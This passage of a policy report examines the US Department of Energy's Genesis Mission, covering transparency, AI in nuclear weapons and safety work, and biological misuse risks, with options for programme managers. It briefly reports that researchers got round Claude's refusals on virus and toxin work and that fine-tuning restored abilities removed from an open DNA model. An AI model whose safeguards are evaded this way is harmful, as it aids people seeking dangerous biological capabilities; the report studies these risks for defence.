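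The consortium also finds partnerships among members, strengthens their joint responses to funding opportunities, promotes DOE's funding calls and tracks the success of projects, according to slides from the DOE Office of Science (2026). Members would have an unfair advantage if they learned about a call before everyone else, and a body that serves its members may not be the best judge of whether their projects succeeded. An outside research organisation, RTI International, does at least run the consortium's daily work through TechWerx, a DOE-supported group that it manages.

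Nvidia is an example of how a company's roles can overlap. It makes the chips for two of DOE's planned supercomputers, is a partner in the mission and takes part in at least two of the 58 biological and environmental projects. When DOE announced its call for projects in March 2026, Darío Gil was taking part in a session at Nvidia's annual conference, according to Nuclear News' *DOE announces Genesis Mission request for applications* (2026). This is a reason to publish which decisions the company takes part in, though none of it is evidence of improper influence.

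There is also evidence that companies did not set the mission's first research agenda. According to a Genesis Mission (2026) slide presentation, the agenda began in late 2024 with 134 submissions from DOE's own offices. A first review reduced these to 33 topics, nine of them from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons. DOE then merged duplicates, leaving 26. The 24 organisations signed their memorandums about a year after the submissions.

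Companies may still have influenced DOE's offices informally, and they could have more influence in future. The founding order requires the secretary to review the list of challenges every year, and the consortium now gives companies regular contact with the officials who carry out that review. A programme manager can reduce the risk by asking working-group members to declare their financial interests and publishing the declarations with the meeting minutes. A company could then give technical advice on a test, but it should not vote on one that its own product has to pass.

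### What Congress and auditors can obtain

Legislators questioned Gil about the mission at a House Science Committee hearing in December 2025. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reports that Gil named several measures of success: computing capacity, the size and quality of datasets, the ability of AI models to solve problems, and whether scientists adopt the models. These measures cover the mission's tools and their use, so they would not show whether American science had become twice as productive.

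When Representative Jeff Hurd asked about timing, Gil gave no timeframe, although DOE's productivity goal has a ten-year deadline. Zhang also found that the $320 million in awards Gil highlighted appeared to combine new work with programmes DOE had already planned. Some of the competitions had opened in 2024, before the mission existed, so counting the full amount as new spending would overstate what the order achieved in its first weeks.

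The mission's cost is hard to trace because legislators have to piece it together from different federal accounts. The Institute for Progress noted that the president's 2027 budget did not directly request money for Genesis, and DOE has paid for earlier awards from several sources. The Senate's draft limit on Genesis-related work across three DOE offices would make the cost somewhat easier to trace, because DOE would have to decide which spending counts as Genesis.

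Hearings depend on legislators asking the right questions, while auditors can examine contracts and payments directly. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) does this for Congress, and DOE has its own inspector general. Their work is thorough but slow. A year-long audit would outlast a nine-month project, so it would be more useful for improving the next round of awards than for correcting the current one.

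Members of the public can request records under the Freedom of Information Act. Agencies can withhold classified and confidential commercial information, among other things. The law generally covers records that an agency holds, so requesters may be unable to get documents held only by a company or the consortium's administrator. They also need to know that a project exists before they can ask for its records.

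### What security and confidentiality cover

DOE has good reasons to keep some facts secret. A dataset on nuclear weapons materials, or an AI model trained on it, could help a foreign government. Companies may also refuse to share unreleased products if the public can read the specifications.

Most of the facts critics want are less sensitive than these. DOE has published the names of partners on Livermore projects and the value of its largest award. Oak Ridge published the main terms for sharing the Lux supercomputer with AMD. These examples suggest that, in many projects, DOE can disclose a company's role and the amount of public money without harming security or business.

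Security officials have a stronger argument when they say that a project's title, building, dates and machine hours, even if each is harmless alone, could together reveal that a weapons laboratory had gained a new capability. This supports withholding the building or the exact dates for some projects, but it does not justify hiding the budget of a project that studies clouds.

DOE also has a practical reason to wait before publishing amounts. It warned in its July announcement that selection was not a commitment to provide funding, because it still had to negotiate with each team and could withdraw. Publishing an expected amount too early could mislead people or weaken DOE's position in the negotiations. This reason no longer applies once both sides have signed.

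### A public project register

A programme manager's best response is a public register with one entry for each project and the same fields in every entry. DOE already holds much of this information in applications and award documents. A workable version could look like this:

| Field | What to publish | What a team may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Title, research question and national challenge | Classified uses |
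| People | Lead scientist, institutions and DOE programme manager | Names of staff in sensitive posts |
| Public money | Amount, source and dates | Normally nothing |
| Company support | Each company's role and what it supplies | Prices and unreleased products |
| Compute | Machines, hours awarded and hours used | Use of classified machines |
| Models and data | Main models, versions and sources of data | Model files, and classified or personal data |
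| Facilities | Site, type of laboratory and new construction | Exact location and security arrangements |
| Review | Who reviewed the project, when and with what decision | Details that could help someone cause harm |
| Interests | Financial ties and seats on working groups | Exact value of personal investments |
| Weapons or classified links | Whether any exist | What they are |
| Outcome | Whether the project continued, changed or ended, and why | Results awaiting publication or a patent |

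The register should keep listing projects that end early. According to the DOE Office of Science's *Genesis Mission RFA FAQs* (2026), Phase I projects will end if DOE does not select them for a Phase II award. If the department announces only the winners, outsiders will learn which workflows succeeded but not how many failed or why.

The field on weapons links would be the most difficult, because for some projects even a "yes" could reveal too much. Teams would need the option to withhold the answer. They should mark any withheld field as such, because readers could not tell whether a blank one was secret or had been overlooked. They should also give a general reason, such as "classified" or "commercial", and set a date to review the decision. For example, if a company asks DOE not to name an unreleased chip, the team should add the name when the chip goes on sale.

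Project teams and programme managers should not make the final decision on what to withhold, since both may want to avoid embarrassment. A classification officer could check claims about security, and a DOE lawyer outside the programme could check commercial claims. The inspector general could examine a sample of these claims each year and publish how many were unjustified. Members and staff of congressional committees with the right security clearances could see the full entries.

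The work would be manageable at the mission's current size. With 11 fields for each of 297 projects, the register would have 3,267 entries. If teams withheld 5% of them, one person could review the roughly 163 claims in about four weeks, at an hour each. Claims about classified work could take much longer, so the manager should begin with the projects from DOE's open funding calls, since most of those projects probably have few secrets.

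A manager can require teams to supply this information as a condition of their awards, and make later payments depend on keeping it up to date. These conditions would not cover consortium members that receive no award, or projects that other agencies fund. To include them, the White House would have to instruct the agencies to use the same register, or Congress would have to require it by law.

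## Weapons research and civilian science on one platform

The Genesis Mission covers both childhood cancer research and the design of nuclear weapons components, and the agencies responsible for each are supposed to share the platform DOE is building. Critics object that a programme presented as science is speeding up weapons work. They also fear that AI will make hazardous sites work faster than safety staff, environmental reviewers and the public can follow.

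Some of the mission's work has the stated purpose of developing a weapon or weapon part. Other work has a civilian purpose but also helps weapons designers. Scientific American's *Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons* gives the example of particle accelerators, which physicists use for basic research but can also help reveal how particles behave inside a weapon. A programme manager can identify openly declared weapons work from a project's description. Military uses of civilian work are much harder to rule out, because most advances in materials or simulation have some.

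### The nuclear challenges

By Scientific American's count, seven of the 26 challenges that DOE published in February 2026 concern nuclear weapons and nuclear security. The Department of Energy described them in these terms:

| Challenge | What AI would do | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency response | Combine sensor readings, simulations and intelligence reports | Response in hours instead of days |
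| Proliferation | Search satellite images and other data for signs of illicit nuclear activity | Earlier detection |
| Attribution | Analyse nuclear material or debris to trace its source | Faster identification of who is responsible |
| Historic data | Turn eight decades of paper records and test results into searchable data | Better information for research, design and production |
| Experimental capacity | Schedule experiments and steer them as they run | More experiments at crowded facilities |
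| Design and production | Link weapons design to manufacturing in a closed loop | New weapons in "a fraction of the traditional time and cost" |
| Safety and "red tape" | Draft safety analyses and work plans | Planning and documentation time cut by more than half |

Three of the seven challenges, those on emergencies, proliferation and attribution, are mainly defensive, while the other four support the US arsenal. The seven do not include the plan for new weapons materials, which covers the automated search for ways to purify plutonium. NNSA, DOE's nuclear weapons agency, also leads that work, so eight is a fairer total.

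In July 2026 the Department of Energy added a plan to use AI agents in the design, testing and certification of conventional and nuclear weapons. Certification is the formal judgement that a weapon will work as intended. The laboratories certify nuclear weapons without explosive nuclear tests, using simulations, old test data and smaller experiments.

Under the plan, agents would turn a designer's requirements into a simulation, choose the tests likely to yield the most information, and sort the results so that experts look at the most important ones. Engineers could monitor and steer the process throughout, but as with the plutonium search, an engineer could certify a component without seeing an odd result that an agent ranked as unimportant. DOE expects development to take months instead of years, and it singles out large metal castings and forgings as a bottleneck.

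DOE also changed its promises about human control between February and July. The new list describes AI tools for weapons experiments and production as "human-supervised" and keeps weapons staff responsible for the most serious technical judgements. However, it drops the earlier call for approval gates and audit logs at experimental facilities, and its text on nuclear emergencies no longer mentions human approvals. The challenge on safety and red tape is also gone, although DOE may be pursuing that work elsewhere.

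### Whether a science programme is speeding up weapons work

Officials have said that Genesis is meant to speed up weapons work. When NNSA asked outside organisations for ideas, it described its part of the mission as including "accelerating nuclear weapons development timelines". In June 2026, NNSA (2026) announced Aires Tide, a flight test vehicle it designed with AI, and called it the first tangible demonstration of the Genesis platform.

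These public statements weaken any claim that the government is hiding the military side. Critics could more reasonably object that the White House gives it too little emphasis. The White House listed the weapons-component plan under "Building American Industrial Strength", between biology and space data, while DOE listed the same plan under threats to the nation.

The number of challenges is a poor measure of the military share, and spending would be a better one. Nuclear work fell from eight of the 26 challenges in February (31%) to six of the 33 in July (18%), yet the July list contains the more ambitious plan for weapons.

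How serious this objection is depends partly on what one thinks of nuclear weapons. People who want a smaller arsenal will object to any programme that speeds up weapons development, however openly officials describe it. Those who support a larger arsenal may still agree that a university team should know if the metal fatigue model it built for wind turbines is going to a weapons laboratory.

Herbert Lin, who studies international security at Stanford University, thinks the change is smaller than it sounds. He told Scientific American that AI is "just another way of doing computers", and computers have been part of weapons work for decades. NNSA's head, Brandon Williams, similarly said that the agency had been the world's leading customer for high-performance computing for 30 years because it models thermonuclear explosions (FedScoop, *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection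 amid Genesis Mission*, 2026).

Lin also pointed out that nobody in the military or the National Security Council is proposing to let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. None of the Genesis challenges includes this either. The closest is the work on attribution, which would give leaders faster evidence about whom to retaliate against after a nuclear attack. Lin's warning that many people wrongly treat AI as an oracle, particularly when they assess actual or possible attacks, applies to this work.

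Lin's comparison with earlier computing is convincing about the purpose of the work but less convincing about the kinds of errors involved. A conventional weapons simulation calculates results from physical equations, and scientists can compare those results with test data. A language model produces likely text, which can be fluent but wrong. Laboratories therefore need different checks for an AI-written safety analysis than for a simulation of an explosion.

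### Faster work at hazardous sites

Tri-Valley CAREs, the group that monitors Livermore, has raised objections about safety that do not depend on anyone's view of nuclear weapons. Its argument can be set out in four steps:

1. AI can shorten the time needed to write safety documents and prepare experiments.
2. Safety staff, environmental reviewers and the public will not speed up to the same degree.
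3. A mistake in a safety document can leave workers without the right protection.
4. Therefore, workers and neighbours will face more risk unless oversight grows along with the pace of work.

The evidence for the first step comes from civilian reactor projects. In a DOE demonstration, Everstar's AI tool drafted a 208-page chapter of a reactor licence application in about a day, according to Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026). A team would normally need four to six weeks. The total time saved would be smaller, because experts still have to review and correct the draft.

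Environmental review illustrates the second step. If a site's review assumed 100 experiments a year and AI scheduling raises the number to 150, the site could produce 50% more waste than the reviewers considered, even if each experiment stays within its own limits. Tri-Valley CAREs fears that managers will treat many small changes as internal decisions, even when those changes affect the surrounding community.

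Independent oversight of these sites was already difficult. Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) to check safety at DOE's defence nuclear facilities, and the law requires DOE to give the board prompt access to them. In July 2026 the board told Congress that DOE had explicitly denied eight of its requests in six months, and called its problems with access the most significant in its history (DNFSB, 2026).

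The denials covered schedules for safety documents at the Nevada test site. They also covered the technical reviews behind exemptions from nuclear safety rules at Pantex, the Texas plant where workers assemble and dismantle nuclear weapons. In several cases, NNSA replied that the material was internal or fell outside the board's responsibilities.

Only one of the board's five seats was filled at the time, according to Exchange Monitor's *DOE still restricting access to federal nuclear defense safety watchdog*. The board also stopped publishing its weekly and monthly site reports while it reviewed sensitive content with DOE, according to Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*. The board's letter strongly supports the view that oversight is not keeping up, although it does not mention AI or Genesis. The board also linked its concern to a considerable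 increase in production at the sites and to changes in the rules.

DOE can reply that slow paperwork is itself a safety problem. DNFSB's *Review of the Los Alamos Plutonium Facility Documented Safety Analysis* (2025) offers some support. A documented safety analysis sets out a nuclear facility's hazards and the controls that protect people from them. In August 2025 the approved analysis for the Los Alamos plutonium facility still followed a standard from 1994, and NNSA was reviewing a draft that its contractor had submitted 16 months earlier. Faster drafting could help replace old analyses, provided someone checks the new ones properly.

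### What a reviewer would need to notice

DOE and Livermore both accept that people must oversee AI and validate its results. Whether that oversight protects workers depends on what the reviewers can see.

For example, suppose an AI tool drafts a hazard analysis for a workshop where a job releases 30 grams of toxic vapour an hour. According to a 2019 record, the ventilation moves 3,000 cubic metres of air an hour. The average concentration would settle at 10 milligrams per cubic metre, below the limit of 15, so the draft lists respirators as unnecessary. But a technician has since installed a smaller fan, which moves 1,500 cubic metres an hour. The true concentration would be 20 milligrams per cubic metre, a third above the limit.

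A trial at Idaho National Laboratory found an error that is easier to catch. For *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (2026), Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues had a Microsoft tool draft one chapter of a safety analysis for a test facility with a hypothetical gas-cooled reactor. The design document limited leaks from the containment building to 5,500 cubic centimetres a second, but the draft gave the limit as 10,500, a number that appeared in none of the source documents. Nuclear safety analysts also found features in the draft that belonged to other types of reactor.

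After reading one chapter, the analysts still estimated that the draft would save about half the time of writing the document by hand. The researchers did not time people doing the work both ways. The tool ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Two newer models gave the correct leak limit when the researchers asked them to write the same section, so current tools would probably make fewer mistakes of this kind.

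A better model might not catch the problem with the fan. A reviewer can find the wrong leak limit by opening the design document, but the 2019 ventilation record gives the same 3,000 as the draft. Mandelli, Wang and O'Rear propose a system that treats the chain of evidence, not the language model, as the authority for a safety report. This would help prevent invented numbers, but an outdated record could still be accepted as good evidence.

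To notice the smaller fan, the reviewer would need the date of the ventilation record and a list of later changes to the workshop. Everstar's AI tool might flag a conflict between the 2019 record and a later maintenance order, since a DOE spokesperson says it can identify inconsistent information across documents. In the Idaho trial, however, the function for checking a whole document was not working. If the technician never recorded the new fan, the reviewer would have to measure the airflow or ask someone who works there.

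The reviewer also needs time. If the analysis contains 200 figures and each takes 10 minutes to trace and check, the full job takes about 33 hours. A reviewer given one eight-hour day could check 48 of them. The hours AI saves in drafting could go to checking the rest, but only if the manager does not use them to shorten the schedule.

### Options for managers

A programme manager can put weapons work and civilian science in separate access domains, each with its own data, machines and user accounts, and have a named person approve every transfer between them. NNSA has taken a step in this direction by authorising a cloud system, developed with Amazon Web Services, to process secret weapons data. It will use the system for Genesis work. But several of the nuclear challenges call for tools that work across classified and unclassified networks, which will create pressure to allow more transfers.

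Separating classified and civilian work protects secrets better than it keeps civilian science from being used for weapons. A model trained on classified data should stay in the classified domain, because its answers could reveal that data. But a weapons laboratory can copy any published model. For unpublished work, the manager can require the laboratory to tell a team before using that team's model, and can let teams state in their award agreements whether they accept military use.

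Written rules should specify where AI may help with safety documents. DNFSB has such a policy for its own staff, DNFSB's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covers contractors and interns as well as employees. Its next scheduled review is in 2031, which is too late for rules about tools that change every few months. A manager could begin with rules like these and review them twice a year:

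| Task | What AI may do | What a person must do |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise an approved document | Write the summary | Compare the main figures with the original |
| Analyse hazards | Write a draft and list conflicts between records | Check on site the figures that determine protection |
| Choose protective equipment and other controls | Suggest options | Decide and record the reason |
| Start or restart hazardous work | Collect the documents | Decide |

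Independent verification means that the analysis is checked by someone outside the project who does not answer to the person responsible for its schedule. A second AI model is a weak substitute if it relies on the same old records. The company that supplies the tool should not do the checking either. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) warns of a further conflict of interest, because AI companies are investing in the nuclear firms they want to power their data centres.

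The manager can test the whole process before relying on it. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation (GAINE)* (Boring, Spielman and colleagues, 2026) offers a structured way to decide how to evaluate language models for nuclear uses. The manager could also put 10 outdated records into a practice file and count how many the reviewers find. If they miss four, the site needs a better review before it uses AI drafts for real jobs.

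Drafts would be easier to review if they stated what is uncertain. In the workshop example, the draft should give the ventilation rate as 3,000 cubic metres an hour, recorded in 2019 and not checked since. It should add that workers need respirators if the rate falls below 2,000. A reviewer would then know which figure to check first, and a technician who fits a smaller fan would see that the job must stop until someone has revised the analysis.

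## How automated biology adds to the risk of misuse and accident

Biology poses a different problem from nuclear weapons because thousands of ordinary laboratories do biological research, whereas the US government owns the country's weapons plutonium and controls the sites that handle it. Tools that help one team design a vaccine may also help another make a virus more dangerous.

Dual-use exposure is the added chance of harm that a programme creates by widening access to data, models and automated laboratories. Copying a dataset that anyone can download hardly changes a national laboratory's exposure, but exposure may rise if the laboratory also cleans the data, trains a model on them and gives 2,000 new users access to both.

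Harm can come from misuse, when someone deliberately makes or releases a dangerous agent, or from accidents in legitimate work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) calls preventing misuse biosecurity and preventing accidents biosafety. Specialists at a meeting described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) said that AI chatbots could lower barriers for novices, while biological design tools could extend what experts can do.

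The critics' argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI models supply biological knowledge and designs.
2. Automated laboratories carry out experiments that used to need skilled hands.
3. Many specialised biological models have few safeguards.
4. National programmes connect models, data and laboratories, and give more people access to them.
5. Therefore, these programmes raise the chance of misuse and accidents unless they add safeguards of their own.

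*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) made an early version of this argument. It predicted that laboratory robots could reduce the need for hands-on skill. It also pointed out that the Soviet and Iraqi bioweapons programmes had struggled to coordinate large teams in secret. AI agents could ease that problem by letting a small group do the work of a large one.

### Help for novices

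AI models answer biology questions very well. A researcher writing for METR, which tests AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026).

Novices can use this knowledge for work on a computer. Chan and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet across eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. Scale Labs, one of the organisations behind the study, reported that the novices with AI did better than trained experts on several tests.

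The evidence from physical laboratories is much weaker. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet without AI. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that screen for dangerous requests.

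Over eight weeks in mid-2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model how scientists make a virus from a known genetic sequence. The trial used a type of virus commonly used in gene therapy. Participants received safety training but no protocols, and had to work out which materials they needed.

Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three tasks in the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%).

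Too few people succeeded for the trial to rule out an effect of AI. If two more people in the AI group had finished, its success rate would have been 7.8%, higher than the internet group's. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they saw, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

The AI group did better on some smaller measures. It succeeded more often at growing human cells (68.8%, compared with 55.3% of the internet group), although the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

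Hong and colleagues combined the results and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range is 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have made no difference or hindered people, but a very large benefit from those models is unlikely.

One explanation for the modest effect is tacit knowledge, which people learn more by practice than by reading. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which fits this explanation because videos can show how to handle cells. But the models also often gave wrong advice, according to an analysis of the participants' chats by the research organisations SecureBio and RAND, summarised in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Better models could remove that problem, even if novices still need practice.

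The results therefore provide little evidence about the most capable models of late 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against using them to estimate the worst case, or the effect of AI connected to tools that automate laboratory work. Their trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, steps that could stop a real attacker.

The UK AI Security Institute found that models had improved at answering biology questions but still struggled to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, from start to finish, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026). *The AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026) concluded that AI did not yet help novices much with hands-on work but helped them substantially with computational biology.

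### Help for experts

Experts are better placed than novices to use AI because they can recognise bad advice and often already have a laboratory. Even a small improvement may matter more for them. If AI raises a novice's chance of completing a difficult project from 0.1% to 0.2%, the chance doubles but rises by only 0.1 percentage points. An increase from 40% to 50% for an expert team is a smaller relative gain, but at 10 percentage points it is 100 times larger in absolute terms.

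In September 2026, Anthropic reported five cases in which researchers in unnamed countries had tried to use its Claude model for potentially dangerous work with viruses or toxins, according to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, which relays reporting by The Guardian. Some of them got around the restrictions after Claude blocked their first requests.

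One of the five cases involved planning experiments on bird flu. Legitimate laboratories do similar research to prepare for pandemics, so the request alone does not prove that the researchers meant harm. The cases show that people with relevant skills want AI help, but not how much more they could achieve with it. Filippa Lentzos, a security scholar at King's College London, told The Guardian that AI amplifies existing expertise in such cases rather than replacing it.

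The findings about experts matter more to the Genesis Mission than those about novices, because most of its users are trained scientists. Chan and colleagues warn that insiders can bypass identity checks, authorisation and monitoring. Vetting that keeps outsiders off the platform would do little to stop a qualified researcher who already has an account.

### What automated laboratories add

Software can already direct some physical experiments. Chan and colleagues describe three laboratory tests in which code written by an OpenAI model directed a robot to assemble DNA correctly. They also describe BioMARS, a robotic system that grew cells about as well as people by hand. In the novice trial, about 45% of the internet group failed at growing cells, so automation could remove an obstacle for people who can use the equipment.

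Equipment that works well on a planned task may be much less useful when something unexpected happens. The position paper *AI Scientist Agents and Biosecurity* argues that AI agents are increasingly good at planning long projects and working with robots, but still struggle with hands-on manipulation, ambiguous physical results and open-ended troubleshooting. For example, an agent might follow a protocol perfectly but be unable to identify why a sample has turned cloudy.

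The same paper concludes that the near-term danger comes mainly from groups that can combine AI agents with well-organised laboratories, especially well-funded ones outside government. It also identifies some kinds of attack on agriculture as a concern. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, there is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a bioweapons project or run unsupervised experiments to create a dangerous agent.

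Automation can therefore carry out laboratory work only where someone has already built suitable equipment, but building it is one aim of national programmes. For example, Jassi Pannu, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told Congress in *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology* (2025) that Ginkgo Bioworks had announced a $47 million federal contract to build an autonomous microbial laboratory at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a DOE site.

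Such a laboratory needs to control more than who enters the building, because a person with a stolen account might be able to order an experiment from another city without knowing how to perform it. Responsibility can also become unclear. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026), a plan for developing self-driving laboratories, warns that when agents act across several institutions, it may be hard to say who is answerable for a decision.

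### Missing safeguards on biological models

Unlike chatbots, specialised biological models usually cannot refuse a request that sounds dangerous, because they work with DNA or protein sequences and have no way to detect the user's intent. Chan and colleagues conclude that most protection has to come from controls around these models, such as limits on who can use them.

Those controls are often missing. The same review cites a survey that identified 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. Researchers examined 57 of the most advanced and found that 82.5% had at least one open-source component. Of the tools they considered potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source. They found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how freely available it was, which suggests that developers were not reserving their strictest controls for the riskiest tools.

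Pannu similarly told Congress that developers often release biological models without basic safety assessments. One reason may be a lack of guidance. She told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026) that developers have no expert-backed list of which data pose meaningful risks, so some make their best guess and leave out data on viruses.

The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans from its training data. This made the model worse at tasks involving those viruses, but other researchers later recovered some of the missing ability by training it further. They could do this because the developers had published the model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned. Once weights are public, the developer can no longer withdraw the model or monitor how people use it.

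There is stronger evidence that safeguards are missing than that their absence has caused harm. According to Chan and colleagues, no published study has shown a new human pathogen that AI designed and laboratory tests confirmed to work. AI has designed working viruses that infect bacteria, which is a much narrower achievement. Quite a few scientists think current safeguards are enough, according to MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026).

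### Whether a national platform widens access

The premise about national platforms is the least certain because it depends on choices that DOE has not fully explained. Many of the Genesis Mission's biology projects, such as BIND, which works on proteins for mineral recovery, probably add little risk. A platform that verifies its users and tracks their work may also be safer than open tools that anyone can run at home.

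The platform could still increase risk by making it easier to combine tools. A dataset, a design model and a robotic laboratory may each pass a separate review without anyone considering what one user could do with all three. The Federation of American Scientists reported that, for this reason, specialists wanted evaluators to look at whole systems.

Publishing a dangerous model may have a longer-lasting effect than giving a suspicious user access to the platform, because DOE can close the user's account, but people can keep copies of the model indefinitely. A platform with excellent security could therefore still create considerable risk through what its projects release.

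### The case for more attention to accidents

GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, argues that governments have focused too much on deliberate attacks. Its paper *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* points out that laboratory accidents are a well-documented source of harm in both legitimate research and illicit weapons programmes. Accidents are more common than deliberate attacks but usually less serious. AI may increase the number of accidents by letting more people attempt more ambitious experiments.

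Automation can raise the risk of a serious accident by increasing the number of experiments, even if each one is fairly safe. Suppose a laboratory runs 100 hazardous experiments a year, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a serious accident. The chance of at least one serious accident each year is about 1%. If automation raises the number of experiments to 5,000 and nothing else changes, the chance rises to about 39%. To bring it back to 1%, the laboratory would have to make each experiment about 50 times safer.

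Automation might make individual experiments safer. A robot does not get tired, and keeping people out of the room exposes fewer of them to infection. But a robot with the wrong setting may repeat the same mistake in hundreds of experiments before anyone notices. There is not enough evidence to say which effect will be larger.

GovAI is particularly concerned about "grey zone" actors, such as hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories, whose intentions are harmless or unclear but who may handle dangerous materials without proper safety procedures. This concern applies less directly to national laboratories, which have much more safety expertise. But a national programme could still add to the problem by publishing tools that less experienced groups use.

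To reduce the risk, GovAI proposes a central register of accidents and near misses in which AI played a part. It also calls for physical containment standards for self-driving laboratories, including conditions that would stop an experiment for review. A register would help settle whether automation makes laboratories safer, but only if people report their mistakes. A programme manager could encourage this by promising not to cut a team's funding for honestly reporting a near miss.

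### Benefits for vaccines and treatments

The same capabilities could also protect people from disease. According to Chan and colleagues, researchers used AI models of proteins during the COVID-19 pandemic to predict how the virus might change and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. Pannu expects AI to help detect outbreaks earlier, manage medical supplies and develop better materials for reusable respirators.

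Some benefits may already be reaching patients. Engadget's *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab* reports that a Californian laboratory claims to have used AI to create a virus that attacks antibiotic-resistant bacteria and to have given it to a patient. The claim alone does not show that the treatment worked.

Governments have a strong reason to support such research because, as Pannu notes, private companies have too little incentive to invest in biodefence. A company may earn nothing from a vaccine for an outbreak that never happens. In October 2026 the UK announced a new organisation to help fill this gap, with total backing of up to £300 million, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). About two-thirds of this is AI model credits and other support from OpenAI and Anthropic, so, like the company pledges to the Genesis Mission,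 much of it cannot pay for vaccine trials.

The risks may also arrive before the benefits. AI can shorten the search for a vaccine, but a manufacturer still has to test it on people and produce millions of doses. Someone who wants to cause harm does not have to prove that a product is safe, so faster design does not guarantee that defence will stay ahead of misuse.

A broad ban on AI in biology would be a poor response to these risks. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that widespread restrictions could slow medicine, public health and defensive research. Most biological research needs no special controls, so a manager can reduce much of the risk by focusing on the few projects that create the most dangerous capabilities.

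### Options for programme managers

Project selection is the easiest stage at which to start screening, because the team has not built anything yet and can still change its plans. The manager should ask what the finished data, model or laboratory could be used for, as well as what the team intends. Looking only for words such as "virus" would miss important cases. For example, researchers repurposed a drug-discovery model to list tens of thousands of potentially toxic molecules within hours.

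A simple screen could sort projects like this:

| What the project would create | Example | Condition of the award |
|---|---|---|
| Little that could help cause serious harm | Proteins for recovering minerals | Normal safety rules |
| A useful tool with possible dangerous uses | A model that designs harmless viruses to carry gene therapies | Independent evaluation before release |
| Data or tools that could make a pandemic more likely or more severe | Vaccine research on how a virus escapes immunity | Secure access, specialist review and human approval of high-risk experiments |

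Screening all 297 first-year Genesis projects at 20 minutes each would take 99 hours. If 30 of them needed a full day with a specialist, that would add about six working weeks for one person. The manager should repeat the screen when a project changes substantially, for example when a team connects its model to a robotic laboratory. Teams should also need permission to let an agent buy biological materials without human approval.

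This screening is worth doing even where US research policy does not require it. Companies that make custom DNA can add another check by screening orders, but a manager should not rely on them to catch a project that DOE should have questioned earlier.

Tiered access can protect the most sensitive data while leaving the rest open. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five levels for new biological data. The lowest covers the vast majority of data and has no restrictions. The highest covers data that could help an AI model learn how to make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than their natural forms. More than 100 researchers have endorsed controls on this kind of data.

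At the stricter levels, scientists would bring their software into a secure research environment, run it on the data there and take out only results that had passed a check. Health researchers already use similar systems for patient records. However, Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that these systems are still unproven for training very large AI models, which may need special computing clusters.

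Their classification is also provisional. It is based on the assumption that data on what a virus does are especially important for dangerous capabilities, but some models make useful predictions from genetic sequences alone. If that becomes more common, the levels will need to change. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on data about a virus that is causing a major outbreak, because doctors and vaccine developers need to share those data quickly.

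Similar levels can apply to models. A manager could publish low-risk models, let approved researchers use riskier ones through a monitored service, and keep the weights of the most dangerous ones private. GovAI would require proof of good biosafety practice for access to high-risk models. This would reduce accidents as well as misuse, since a well-meaning user may still have an unsafe laboratory.

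Access controls can concentrate research further, because a large laboratory has staff to complete security forms and a small university may not. The manager could pay for a shared secure environment, help small teams apply and promise a decision within ten working days. Refused applicants should be able to appeal to someone outside the project, especially if the people who run the environment also compete with them for grants.

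Before release, evaluators should test the model together with the tools that users will connect to it. Chan and colleagues warn that an agent with tools can do more than the underlying model and may provide help that the model alone would refuse. If the team plans to publish the weights, evaluators should also check whether further training can restore abilities the developers tried to remove.

A good evaluation has to test current models. At the 2025 meeting that the Federation of American Scientists organised, one participant pointed out that research influencing policy that year had appeared in 2024 and tested models from 2022. A manager could reduce this delay by paying evaluators to begin while a model is still in training and to repeat the main tests after each major update.

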